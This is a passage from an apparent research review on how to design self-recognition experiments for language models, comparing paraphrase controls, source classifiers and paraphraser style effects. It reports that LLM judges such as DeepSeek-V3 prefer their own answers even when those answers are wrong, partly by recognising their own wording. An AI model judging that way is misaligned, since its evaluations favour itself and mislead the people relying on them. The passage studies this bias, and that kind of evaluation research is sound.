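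Claude answers the same question with seven numbered headings, each followed by short bullet points. If GPT-4o mini preserved that layout too, a classifier could tell the two paraphrases apart by format alone. It could also use the advice, since Claude recommends keeping a journal and getting enough sleep, while GPT-4o recommends less social media. The 91.4% figure doesn't show which of these differences the classifier relied on.

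The summaries are better evidence that the classifier uses content, because summarising should remove most of the lists and headings. GPT-4o mini turned the loneliness answer into a single paragraph but kept all eleven suggestions in their original order, along with the phrase "can be challenging, but" from the opening sentence. The 49% retention for summarised chat text may therefore come from a combination of the choice of points, their order and leftover wording.

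The base models write mostly plain text, and markdown alone identified only 38.5% of it. Their retention after paraphrasing was also lower than the other models', at 75%. This is another hint that surviving layout raised the other models' figures, though base models differ from them in other ways, and their text was harder to classify even before paraphrasing.

One result supports Sun and colleagues' reading. When they told the instruct models to answer in plain text without lists or markup, the classifier still scored 91.4%, and when they asked for one paragraph of at most 100 words, it scored 93.0%. The classifier can therefore tell the models apart without relying on markdown or length. But these texts kept each model's own wording, so to test whether content alone identifies the source, an experimenter has to both remove the layout and reword the same text.

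The paraphraser, GPT-4o mini, adds another uncertainty because it has its own style and is closely related to GPT-4o, one of the five candidates.

### Newer tests with the layout removed

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, combined the two steps. They collected answers to 799 prompts from eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 31B and a 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash. As before, the paraphraser was GPT-4o mini, which is related to one of the candidates. Their instruction was much stricter than Sun and colleagues'. They told GPT-4o mini to change the wording and sentence structure throughout, but to keep every claim, number, example and qualification, preserve the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists, and stay within about 15% of the original length.

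In another version, Modarres and colleagues removed the formatting, punctuation and capital letters from the paraphrases, along with the first and last 15 words of all but the shortest texts. They tested simple classifiers on several kinds of features. Chance was 12.5%. Retention is again in brackets.

| Features the classifier could use | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
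| Length, layout, punctuation and repetition | 52.4% | 48.1% (89%) | 23.1% (27%) |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 53.3% (85%) | 41.8% (61%) |
| Words and short strings of letters | 80.1% | 68.2% (82%) | 53.9% (61%) |
| Embeddings | 66.0% | 57.8% (85%) | 41.9% (55%) |
| All combined | 81.4% | 71.9% (86%) | 55.9% (63%) |

The paraphrase preserved length and layout better than anything else, as expected from the instruction. A high score on ordinary paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that content identifies the source. However, the combined classifier kept 63% of its above-chance accuracy after the layout was removed, so layout cannot fully explain its performance.

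It is harder to tell whether the remaining signal is content or wording. The classifier that used only words and strings of letters did almost as well as the combined one, but some of the words that identify a source also show what its writer chose to mention. Embeddings don't separate the two either, because they capture style as well as the meaning they are meant to represent. Modarres and colleagues took the original texts with their beginnings and ends trimmed, then removed formatting, capitals and punctuation but left the remaining words in place. The classifier that used embeddings fell from 60.8% to 50.9%.

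Accuracy varied widely with the type of task. In a separate test on original texts, Modarres and colleagues trained the combined classifier on other sets of prompts and applied it to five kinds of task. It identified the source of 95.3% of the pieces of argument and advice, 87.8% of the creative writing and 84.7% of the explanations, but only 39.4% of the texts that combined supplied notes and 35.9% of the rewrites of a supplied passage. The last two tasks leave a model little freedom over what to say or how to arrange it. News summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues used in their self-recognition study, impose similar limits. A rewriting control on summaries may therefore leave little to recognise, even when the same models are easy to tell apart in essays.

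Sources are harder to identify from short texts. Using paraphrased and stripped text, the classifier identified about 22% of sources from 50 words taken from the beginning or middle of an answer and 27% from the last 50 words, compared with about 50% from the full text. Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. In a two-way test between the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, the combined classifier scored 62.1% on the originals and 55.8% on the paraphrases, where guessing gives 50%.

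Modarres and colleagues made the classifier more accurate by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. For each prompt, they averaged the embeddings of all eight answers and subtracted this average from each embedding, which removed what the answers had in common. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on the originals and from 41.9% to 59.4% on the paraphrased and stripped versions. A recogniser in the paired format can also compare two answers to one prompt, which may partly explain why St. Amand and colleagues found higher median accuracy with pairs than with single texts.

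Image captions provide stronger evidence for content. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o describe the same 10,000 images, using three prompts that asked for increasing detail. A BERT classifier identified the source of 99.7% of the captions, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Two sizes of Qwen2.5, an unrelated model family, then paraphrased the captions under three different prompts. Accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.9%, a retention of at least 94%. It is unclear whether the classifier was retrained on the paraphrases. If it was not, the result is stronger, because the classifier had to rely on cues learnt from the originals.

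They also reduced each caption to a list of keywords, without the surrounding sentences, and a classifier still identified the source 92.9% of the time. This test doesn't isolate content, because the keywords were mostly the source's own vocabulary and a longer caption probably produced a longer list. But the captions clearly differed in what they described. Gemini used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o. A paraphraser that keeps the meaning has to keep most of those colours.

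### Training on the originals or on the rewrites

Sun and colleagues trained their classifiers on labelled examples of rewritten text. A high score therefore shows that the rewrites contain information about their source, but not that a model can recognise them as its own. A model tested for self-recognition gets no such training, so it can identify its paraphrased text only from cues that it already associates with its own writing and that survive paraphrasing.

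*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) shows how much the choice of training data matters. Seven models each wrote 16,384 texts about financial risk, and other models rewrote them in four ways. Guessing the source at random would be right 14.3% of the time. Armstrong trained two classifiers on the original texts only, one using words and the other using short strings of characters, then retrained the character classifier with examples of all four kinds of rewrite included.

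| Rewriting | Words, trained on originals | Characters, trained on originals | Characters, trained with rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.7% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 51.0% | 99.8% |
| Restyled like company filings | 29.0% | 49.0% | 99.3% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection | 46.9% | 44.7% | 99.6% |

The word classifier had scored 98.7% on the original texts, so its retention after paraphrasing was 46%. Paraphrasing would appear to remove much of the evidence if an experimenter trained only on the originals, but almost none if the training data included rewrites. The paraphrases still contained the information, but much of it was in a form that a classifier trained only on the originals had not learned to use.

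The scores close to 100% need some caution. If one model rewords every text under the same instruction, without being told the source, the rewrites can't contain more information about the source than the originals did. Armstrong paraphrased each source's texts with a model from a different family, but does not say whether the same model paraphrased all seven sources. If the paraphrasers differed, the retrained classifier could have identified some sources by their paraphraser. All the texts also came from a single domain.

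In the same study, a neural classifier trained on original texts identified the source of 96.0% of originals but only 9.4% of texts restyled like company filings, below the 14.3% expected by chance. The new style must have made many texts resemble another model's writing, which is also a risk in self-recognition tests.

### Repeated paraphrasing

One paraphrase usually leaves much of the source signal intact. Shahriar, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2025), in *The Erosion of LLM Signatures*, tested whether several would remove it, using research ideas from people and from language models. They took 846 computer science papers published between 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and had language models extract the problem each paper addressed. A language model then proposed its own solution to each problem. Classifiers had to distinguish the human ideas from the machine ones.

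At the first stage, a language model summarised both the opening pages of the paper and the machine's proposal in three paragraphs. At each of the next four stages, a model rewrote the ideas in four styles: a general paraphrase, an explanation for non-experts, a brief summary and a detailed technical account. The same model processed the human idea and its machine counterpart, so a classifier could not tell them apart by the choice of paraphraser. This produced 28,764 texts, 1,692 at the first stage and 6,768 at each later one.

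Shahriar and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rather than accuracy. With equal numbers of human and machine ideas, random guessing gives about 50% on either measure. The table shows the score of the best classifier, a version of BigBird that was also given the research problem, and the mean score of all twelve classifier set-ups. In the last column, 50% is taken as chance and the first stage as the baseline.

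| Stage | Best classifier | Mean of twelve | Retention, best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.3% | 87.2% | – |
| 2 | 83.4% | 72.9% | 79% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 64.9% | 49% |
| 4 | 65.1% | 60.9% | 36% |
| 5 | 63.2% | 57.5% | 31% |

The classifiers did worse at the later stages even though they had four times as much text as at the first. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that classifiers depend mainly on surface features, which repeated paraphrasing removes, and capture little of the underlying ideas. Their paraphrasing instructions make that conclusion doubtful. Even the general paraphrase told the model to extract only the main idea, and the brief summary was for somebody with extremely little time to explain the work. A later request for technical detail cannot restore what an earlier stage dropped. The human and machine ideas may have become harder to tell apart because the paraphrases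 had left out many of the differences between them.

There is no score for the original papers and proposals either. A language model had already reworded both the human and the machine ideas before the first measurement. This probably removed much of the human phrasing, yet the best classifier still scored 92.3%. Words such as "hybrid", "adaptive" and "dynamically" pointed to machine ideas at that stage. These words could be verbal habits, or they could reflect a difference in content if language models tend to propose hybrid and adaptive methods.

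An experimenter who uses repeated paraphrasing in a self-recognition test should run the content checks against the original after every round, because small losses add up and comparing each version only with the previous one can hide them. If the content stays the same while the classifier's score falls, the signal it lost was probably in the text's form.

### Setting up the classifier for a self-recognition test

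The classifier should be tested on the same task as the recogniser. For a paired test, that means training it on texts from the recogniser and one competitor, then having it pick the text in each pair to which it gives the higher probability of being the recogniser's. Chance is then 50% for both. Accuracy at choosing between five or eight sources should not be used instead, because it can be high overall even when two similar models are hard to tell apart.

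All answers to a given prompt, including their rewritten versions, must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the classifier may recognise an answer it has already seen in different wording. Modarres et al. and Shahriar et al. both split their data this way.

Self-recognition studies often collect too few texts to train a classifier. Bai and colleagues had 100 texts of each length from each model, whereas Modarres and colleagues used almost 800 and Sun and colleagues 10,000. The experimenter can generate extra texts for training with new prompts of the same kind and have the same paraphraser reword them. This adds little to the cost because the recogniser doesn't need to judge the extra texts.

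It is worth training several versions:

- One version trained on originals and tested on rewrites shows whether the cues that identified the source before rewriting still work afterwards.
- Another, trained and tested on rewrites, shows whether any usable information remains.
- A third version, which sees only length and layout, shows how much of that information has nothing to do with wording or content.

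Each version also needs a baseline score on the original texts, just as the recogniser does.

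## The paraphraser's own style as a new cue

A trained classifier can show how much evidence of the source remains in a reworded text. The text also carries stylistic traces of the model that reworded it, because a paraphraser has to replace the source's phrasing with other phrasing. These traces are the paraphraser signature. A recogniser may respond to this signature when it classifies a text as its own or not, and its answer may then depend little on the source.

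Three errors can follow:

- The recogniser claims text from every source, because it did the rewriting itself or because the paraphraser is a relative that writes like it.
- The recogniser disowns text from every source, including its own, because the paraphraser's style is foreign to it.
- The paraphraser changes one source's texts more than the other's, and the difference helps the recogniser tell them apart.

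If the recogniser claims every text as its own, or disowns every text, the share of "yes" answers in an individual test is distorted. This matters less in a paired test with two-sided rewriting, because both texts are affected alike. But even with two-sided rewriting, the paraphraser can change one text more than the other. The recogniser may then still see one text close to its own style and one in a different style, and can score well without using the content.

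### Who counts as the author of a paraphrase

*A Ship of Theseus* (Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2023), the founding study of this problem, takes its name from the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. It asked the same question about texts that a model had paraphrased several times. The texts came from seven sources: people, ChatGPT, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's LLaMA-65B, GLM-130B, BLOOM-7B1 and GPT-NeoX-20B. The models had continued the first 30 words of seven kinds of human text, including news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit posts and Yelp reviews, so the texts from all seven sources covered the same subjects.

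Four paraphrasers then reworded the test texts three times in succession. Two of them, ChatGPT and PaLM 2, were also among the sources of the original texts. The other two were DIPPER, a specialised paraphrasing model that rewrites whole passages, and Pegasus, one that works sentence by sentence. The table shows how well a BERT classifier trained only on the originals could still identify the original source. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the seven kinds of text, and random guessing would give about 0.14.

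| Paraphraser | Original | First paraphrase | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| DIPPER | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Most of the drop in the classifier's score came with the first paraphrase. Its mistakes depended on the paraphraser. It mostly attributed texts reworded by ChatGPT to ChatGPT, and texts reworded by PaLM 2 to PaLM 2. For texts reworded by DIPPER, which was not a candidate author, its wrong answers were spread more evenly over the sources. When Tripto and colleagues counted the paraphraser as the correct author, the score after ChatGPT's first paraphrase was 6.9% below the original score, compared with 57.1% below when they counted the original source as correct.

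Classifiers trained on rewritten text often do much better, so paraphrasing had not necessarily removed the evidence of the source. These falls show that a classifier trained only on a model's original writing will often mistake that model's paraphrases for its original writing. The same problem can affect a recogniser, because its information about its own style probably comes from text it composed. If it also paraphrases the competitor's texts, as the judge does in Mahbub and Feng, it can be expected to misidentify some of them as its own.

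Tripto and colleagues also measured how far each paraphrase had moved from its original, using 623 features for style and embeddings for content. Style changed much more than content. In one example, GLM-130B wrote an abstract about image-generating networks, and ChatGPT paraphrased it once. The paraphrase's style was closer to ChatGPT's own abstract on the subject (a similarity of 0.976) than to the GLM original (0.898), but its content was still closer to the GLM original (0.952) than to ChatGPT's abstract (0.891).

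Human and ChatGPT texts kept their style relatively well through successive paraphrases, while texts from PaLM 2 and GLM-130B changed substantially. Informal writing such as Reddit posts and reviews also changed more than news and scientific abstracts. Two-sided rewriting with a single paraphraser would therefore have altered some of these sources more than others.

Tripto and colleagues argue that who counts as the author of a paraphrase depends on why we want to know. In a dispute over plagiarism in a scientific article, the ideas matter most, so the original writer should remain the author. For detecting machine-written text, style matters most, so they would treat a substantial paraphrase as the paraphraser's work. Where help from language models has become as normal as using a grammar checker, they suggest that the original writer and the paraphraser might share the credit.

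Their own detection results complicate this. They had ChatGPT paraphrase texts and trained BERT to separate human from machine writing. On news articles, BERT scored 0.83 when the original writer counted as the author and 0.60 when the paraphraser did. On answers to questions from Reddit, the scores were 0.51 and 0.88. So even with the same paraphraser, the genre affected whether BERT was better at classifying the original writer or the paraphraser as human or machine.

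The answer key for a self-recognition test also depends on who counts as the author of a paraphrased text. If a recogniser rewords somebody else's essay and then says "yes" when asked whether it wrote the result, the experimenter will mark this as an error, although the recogniser did produce every sentence. It is better to match the prompt to the key by asking, "A model may have reworded this text. Did you write the original version?" The baseline has to use the same prompt so that only the texts differ.

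A style introduced by paraphrasing can also make a text resemble the work of a candidate that had no part in the rewriting. In Armstrong's study of financial texts, a classifier could give no single answer when it was uncertain about the source. This was the usual result after ordinary paraphrasing, and the classifier named a single wrong source for only 0.3% of texts. When the texts were rewritten in the style of company filings, it named a single wrong source for 40.8% of them, and for 85.7% of those from the worst-affected source. If a recogniser reacts in the same way, an unfamiliar paraphraser could lead it to identify reworded texts as its own when the experimenter expected it to reject them.

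### What current models do to the texts they rewrite

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) measured which features make up the signature. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words. Each model rewrote each story three times, under different instructions: improve it while preserving the meaning, improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply rewrite it. He then compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

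When given the general request to improve the story, all three models shifted each of the 13 markers in the same direction. On average, commas became 67% more frequent, contractions 31% less frequent and first-person pronouns 9% less frequent. The share of texts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Vocabulary became more varied, and common function words such as "the" and "of" made up less of the text.

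Van Nuenen summarises the size of these shifts with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The average *d* was 1.11 for the general request and 1.16 for the plain instruction to rewrite, so the word "improve" does not explain the shifts. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice lowered the average to 0.76, 32% less than for the general request.

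The instruction cut the effect on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but the effect on function words and first-person pronouns by only 10–15%. This is a problem for a rewriting control because methods for identifying authors rely heavily on function words, and a person checking the paraphrases will rarely notice these words.

The models also differed in how they paraphrased. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least, with an average *d* of 0.60 under the general request, compared with 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude split them, adding nine. Paraphrased code shows similar differences. *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM* (2025) uses ten features, such as naming consistency and the proportion of comments, to identify which model paraphrased a program.

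To see how much of the original style was left, van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original among the 300 stories, using only stylistic features. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. He matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Claude and Gemini hid the source better but also imposed more of their own style, so choosing a paraphraser in this test involved a trade-off.

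His results also suggest why unequal change is common. Transcripts of spoken stories lost contractions sharply (*d* = −1.15), Reddit posts lost fewer (−0.53) and written recollections hardly any (−0.11). Rewriting pulled the texts towards one polished register, so those that started furthest from it changed the most. *StyleDecipher* (2025) uses this effect to detect machine-written text by rewriting a passage and measuring how stable its style is. A recogniser that sees only the paraphrases can't measure the change directly, but it may detect that one has kept more of its original style.

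When a model rewrites texts in its own style, it also makes them more alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish human texts from before ChatGPT's release. The meaning stayed close to the original by their embedding measure, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95. But the variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model.

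Other evidence suggests that such edits change content more than high similarity scores imply. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with expert feedback and each student's own revision. They gave the drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

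The students' revisions also moved the essays in many different directions in an embedding space, while the models' revisions moved them in a common direction. Some of the models' changes reversed an argument. One student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and left out "perhaps". A paraphraser that pushes both texts in a pair towards the same opinion removes some of the content that the control was meant to preserve.

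These three studies probably overstate the problem for a carefully designed control. The original texts were written by people, so they were less like a model's writing to begin with than another model's text would be. Most of the instructions also invited improvement, and the expert feedback on the essays asked for substantive changes. Strict instructions help, as does limiting what the paraphraser sees. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports that models added new content to reviews they were meant to polish when the prompt included the paper under review, allowed generous length or did not explicitly ask them to preserve the content. In a self-recognition test, the paraphraser should therefore get only the text, without the article or question the source model was responding to.

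### How models react to rewritten text

Recognition is hard to interpret when the same model writes and paraphrases the text, as an early experiment shows. In *AI Content Self-Detection for Transformer-based Large Language Models*, Caiado and Hahsler (2023) had ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Claude each write 50 essays of about 250 words and then rewrite them. In a fresh session, each model judged whether a text matched its own writing pattern and choice of words. For comparison, it also judged 50 unparaphrased human texts from the BBC website.

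| Model | Claimed, own originals | Claimed, own rewrites | Accuracy, originals | Accuracy, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 40% | 83% | 58% |
| Bard | 96% | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Claude | 4% | 80% | 45% | 83% |

Claude failed to recognise almost all of its original essays as its own, but it recognised most of them after rewriting them. ZeroGPT, an outside detector, flagged 12% of Claude's originals and 8% of its rewrites, so by that measure the rewrites were not more obviously machine-written. Claude may have had a recognisable paraphrasing style that did not show in its original essays. Caiado and Hahsler suggest that ChatGPT's result arose because the original essay was in its context when it wrote the paraphrase but not when it judged the text.

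The experiment can't distinguish between such explanations because each model was both source and paraphraser, so its rewrites contained its own content and its own rewriting style. To separate content from style, each model would also have had to judge human essays it had reworded and its own essays reworded by another model. The figures are mainly of historical interest, since the experiment used only 50 essays per group and models from 2023.

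Later work separates the writer from the editor. In Zhu, Bassman and colleagues' *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, one model wrote a story, either the same model or another changed part of it, and the original writer then had to identify the altered part. Across six frontier models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied substantially with the pair of writer and editor. Detection was also asymmetrical, in that one model could be good at finding a second model's edits in its own stories while the second was worse at finding the first model's edits in its own.

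Zhu and colleagues' result makes it plausible that recognisers can detect a foreign paraphraser, and detect some more easily than others. But in this task the writer could look for the sentence that did not fit the ones around it, without recognising its own style. A full paraphrase removes that contrast. Accuracy also fell in longer stories and was lowest for insertions near the beginning or end, which suggests that the surrounding text mattered.

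### The crossed design

The smallest useful crossed design has two sources, the recogniser and a competitor, and two paraphrasers, the recogniser and an unrelated third model. Each paraphraser rewords every text, and the recogniser then judges all four groups one text at a time. The invented figures below show the percentage of texts in each group that the recogniser labels as its own.

| | Recogniser rewrote it | Third model rewrote it | Rewriter effect |
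|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's own text | 70% | 48% | 22 points |
| Competitor's text | 62% | 40% | 22 points |
| Source effect | 8 points | 8 points | |

Reading down a column keeps the paraphraser fixed and changes the source. The recogniser claims its own texts 8 percentage points more often than the competitor's, whichever model did the rewriting. Reading across a row keeps the source fixed and changes the paraphraser. The recogniser claims its own rewrites 22 points more often than the third model's, whoever wrote the originals. In symbols, if *a* and *b* are the top two rates and *c* and *d* the bottom two,

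source effect = [(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)] / 2 = [(70 − 62) + (48 − 40)] / 2 = 8 points

rewriter effect = [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)] / 2 = [(70 − 48) + (62 − 40)] / 2 = 22 points.

This recogniser has some ability to identify its source texts, but it responds far more strongly to who reworded them. An experimenter with only two of the four groups could easily miss that. If the competitor had taken the third model's place and each model had reworded its own texts, the result would be 70% for the recogniser's texts and 40% for the competitor's. That 30-point difference would look like strong recognition, although 22 of the points come from the rewriting. If the two models had reworded each other's texts, the result would be 48% for the recogniser's texts and 62% for the competitor's, and the recogniser would appear to mistake the competitor's writing for its own.

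Comparing texts within one column avoids both mistakes. With the two sources weighted equally, accuracy is (70 + 38) / 2 = 54% when the recogniser rewrites and (48 + 60) / 2 = 54% when the third model does. The paraphraser changes how many texts the recogniser labels as its own, but not how accurately it separates the two sources.

The two effects aren't always additive. Suppose the recogniser labelled 86% of its own texts as its own after rewording them, while the other three rates stayed the same. The source effect would be 24 points in the first column and still 8 in the second, and averaging them to 16 would hide the difference. The recogniser probably hardly altered text that was already in its own style, which the overlap with the originals would show. In that case, the 8 points from the third model are the better estimate of the source effect that remains after real rewording.

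Even those 8 points could come from leftover phrases or layout, so the content and overlap checks are still needed. A small effect also needs a large sample. With 200 texts in each group, the 95% margin of error on the source effect would be about 7 points if all the answers were independent.

Each original should go to every paraphraser, so the columns contain the same material. If one paraphrase fails a check, the experimenter has to remove that original's other versions as well. A column of unaltered texts is a useful baseline. Four sources, four paraphrasers and 100 prompts would require 1,600 rewrites, and the recogniser would judge 2,000 texts including the originals.

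The paired format allows a more direct test of the paraphraser signature. The experimenter shows the recogniser two paraphrases of the same original, one by the recogniser and one by a third model, and asks which one it wrote. If both paraphrases are faithful, they have the same content, so a steady preference must come from the rewriting. Repeating the test on the competitor's originals as well shows whether the preference depends on which model wrote the original.

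Before any of these tests, a classifier trained on originals from the candidate sources can screen prospective paraphrasers by labelling their output. If it attributes most of one paraphraser's output to the recogniser, as BERT did with ChatGPT's paraphrases in Tripto and colleagues' study, that paraphraser is a poor choice for the neutral column.

### Using several unrelated paraphrasers

Repeating the test with more third models shows whether the source effect depends on one paraphraser's style. Source effects of 7, 8 and 10 points under three paraphrasers would be good evidence that the recogniser uses something all three paraphrasers preserve. Effects of 20, 3 and 1 points would suggest that the first paraphraser kept too much of the original wording or treated the sources unequally, and the average of 8 would be misleading.

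When the budget does not allow a fully crossed design, the experimenter can randomly assign one of several paraphrasers to each pair and have it reword both texts. This keeps any one paraphraser's style from appearing in every pair. However, each paraphraser rewords fewer pairs, so differences between paraphrasers will be harder to detect.

Developer and family names are only a rough guide to which models are unrelated. Modarres and colleagues compared large models with smaller ones distilled from them, that is, trained to imitate them. A classifier told Llama 3.1 8B from its smaller descendant 74.6% of the time and Gemma 2 27B from Gemma 2 2B 77.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. But it told Mistral NeMo 12B from its descendant 99.6% of the time. Because closely related models can write very differently, an experimenter should measure how similar the paraphraser's writing is to the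 recogniser's.

Adding more paraphrasers cannot remove a style they all share. Van Nuenen's three models came from different companies but moved every marker in the same direction, and the three models Abdulhai and colleagues tested pushed essays towards a common region of meaning. Averaging over such paraphrasers cancels their individual quirks but leaves the polished, impersonal style they share. A recogniser that writes in the same register might identify paraphrases from all of them as its own. The source effect would still be valid if paraphrasing shifted human and model texts equally, but it would probably shift human texts further.

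A small set of paraphrases written by people would be a useful check. Human paraphrasers are slow and expensive and have their own habits, but they are less likely to share the habits common to language models. If the source effect is similar when people do the paraphrasing, the models' shared style probably did not produce it.

Adding more paraphrasers will not remove features that their instructions tell them to keep. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) bases a detector on the idea that a text's language mainly reflects its editor, while the organisation of its content and the development of its argument mainly reflect its creator. *StoryScope* (2026) provides some evidence for this in fiction. Its classifier identifies machine-written stories by narrative choices, such as how directly one event causes the next and how openly the story states its theme. After Gemini edited clichés, purple prose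 and similar faults out of 278 of its own stories, the classifier's macro F1 fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Gemini was editing its own work and changed only selected passages, so a full paraphrase by another model might lower the score further. But a paraphraser that follows the story sentence by sentence will keep the plot, and a recogniser could still identify its own story by how events unfold.

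## What models recognise once texts have been edited or paraphrased

Experimenters have to test a model to find out whether it uses the evidence left in an edited text. In Mahbub and Feng's tests, replacing words in the judge model's own answer with synonyms lowered recognition, while having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer raised it. They conclude that models recognise their text partly by its wording and, when wording no longer helps, by the opinion it expresses. The evidence for wording is fairly good, but the evidence for opinion comes from a test in which they reworded only one of the two texts.

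### Reading questions with a known answer

Mahbub and Feng used QuALITY, a dataset of four-option multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered the 2,086 questions in the validation set by picking an option and giving a short reason. Each model then acted as a judge. It was shown the passage, the question and two answers, one of them its own, and had to choose the correct one. Separately, it had to identify which answer it had written.

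The judges saw every pair in both orders, and the experimenters discarded any decision that changed with the order. They kept only pairs in which one model had picked the correct option and the other a wrong one.

Most of the analysis covers "harmful" cases, in which the judge's own answer is the wrong one. If a judge prefers its own answer in these cases, the quality of that answer cannot explain the preference. The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell most in these cases. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer to be better in 73% of its comparisons, compared with 66% according to the answer key.

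In the harmful cases, judges tended to prefer the answers they claimed to have written, with a correlation of 0.63 over 6,669 judgements. If a judge preferred its own answer half the time and claimed it half the time, this correlation would mean that it preferred the answer it claimed in about 82% of cases.

Mahbub and Feng take this as support for the view that recognition contributes to self-preference. But a judge that still believes its original option is correct may choose the same text for both questions without recognising its own writing. Some of the correlation may also come from differences between judges, since the larger ones both recognised and preferred their own answers more.

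### Changing two words

The lightest edit replaced two words of the judge's own answer with synonyms chosen by Llama-3.3-70B. The idea came from detectors of machine-written text, some of which rely on small edits changing a model's probabilities more when that model generated the text. If models use similar cues to recognise their own text, replacing two words might be enough to weaken recognition.

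Recognition fell, most clearly among the stronger judges. The judges also chose the correct answer more often in the harmful cases. Four other judges showed the same pattern.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, original | After two synonyms | Chose the correct answer in harmful cases, original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 66.99% | 65.89% | 28.84% | 32.18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.23% | 72.94% | 28.28% | 31.43% |
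| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.17% | 42.84% | 60.56% | 63.94% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.28% | 7.11% | 26.78% | 33.52% |

Recognition fell only slightly. If chance is 50%, Kimi-K2 kept about 94% of its above-chance accuracy and GPT-OSS 20B kept about 87%. A small fall is unsurprising when the edit leaves nearly all of the wording in place, but the result shows only some sensitivity to word choice.

The other two judges started below 50% and moved further away from it. An edit that only made the two texts harder to tell apart should have moved them towards 50%. All four judges became more likely to attribute the competitor's answer to themselves, as they would if they avoided edited text. This reading is uncertain, because Mahbub and Feng do not say how they scored authorship answers that changed with the order of the two texts. If they counted those as errors, chance would be below 50%.

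Several checks tested whether the synonyms had made the answers worse. Thirty annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers, with five people rating each pair in random order and without knowing which version was which. Their 2,500 ratings showed no detectable difference in quality, and a comparison using OpenAI's o3 model also showed little difference. Damaged quality is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the judges may still have picked up on the edits. A language model assigns a probability to every word, and a slightly unusual synonym may affect that probability even if a person wouldn't notice it.

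The third-party check deals with this problem better because each judge also rated pairs written by two other models, before and after the same kind of edit. The synonyms changed a judge's preferences much more when the edited answer was its own. A general dislike of odd synonyms would have affected both kinds of pair about equally, so this is the study's best evidence that the writer's identity mattered.

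The check still doesn't account for how sure each judge is of the answer. In a harmful case, the judge has by definition answered the question wrongly, so it may be unsure and easy to sway. A third-party judge may have answered correctly and be harder to sway. Limiting the comparison to questions that both judges got wrong would remove this difference. The check also measured which answer the judges preferred, not which one they claimed as their own.

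The synonyms also affected cases where the judge's own answer was correct. Over all pairs with one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.35 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It fell by 2.80 points for DeepSeek-V3, although that judge became more accurate in the harmful cases. DeepSeek-V3 must therefore have rejected its own edited answer more often when that answer was correct. Either weaker recognition or a bias against the edited text would have this effect.

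### When the judge paraphrases its competitor

Mahbub and Feng then used judge paraphrasing to try to remove the difference in style altogether, so that both answers would sound like the judge's own. The table shows this condition, the others they tested and one they did not test. In the table, the judge originally chose option B and the competitor chose option C.

| Condition | Reason given for option B | Reason given for option C |
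|---|---|---|
| Original | Judge's | Competitor's |
| Synonym replacement | Judge's, with two words changed | Competitor's |
| Judge paraphrasing | Judge's | Competitor's, reworded by the judge |
| Swapped reasoning | Written by the competitor | Written by the judge |
| Two-sided rewriting (not tested) | Judge's, reworded by a third model | Competitor's, reworded by the same third model |

Paraphrasing by the judge increased both recognition and self-preference, although it was expected to reduce them further. A judge that mistook its paraphrases for its own writing, as BERT did with ChatGPT's, would have scored lower.

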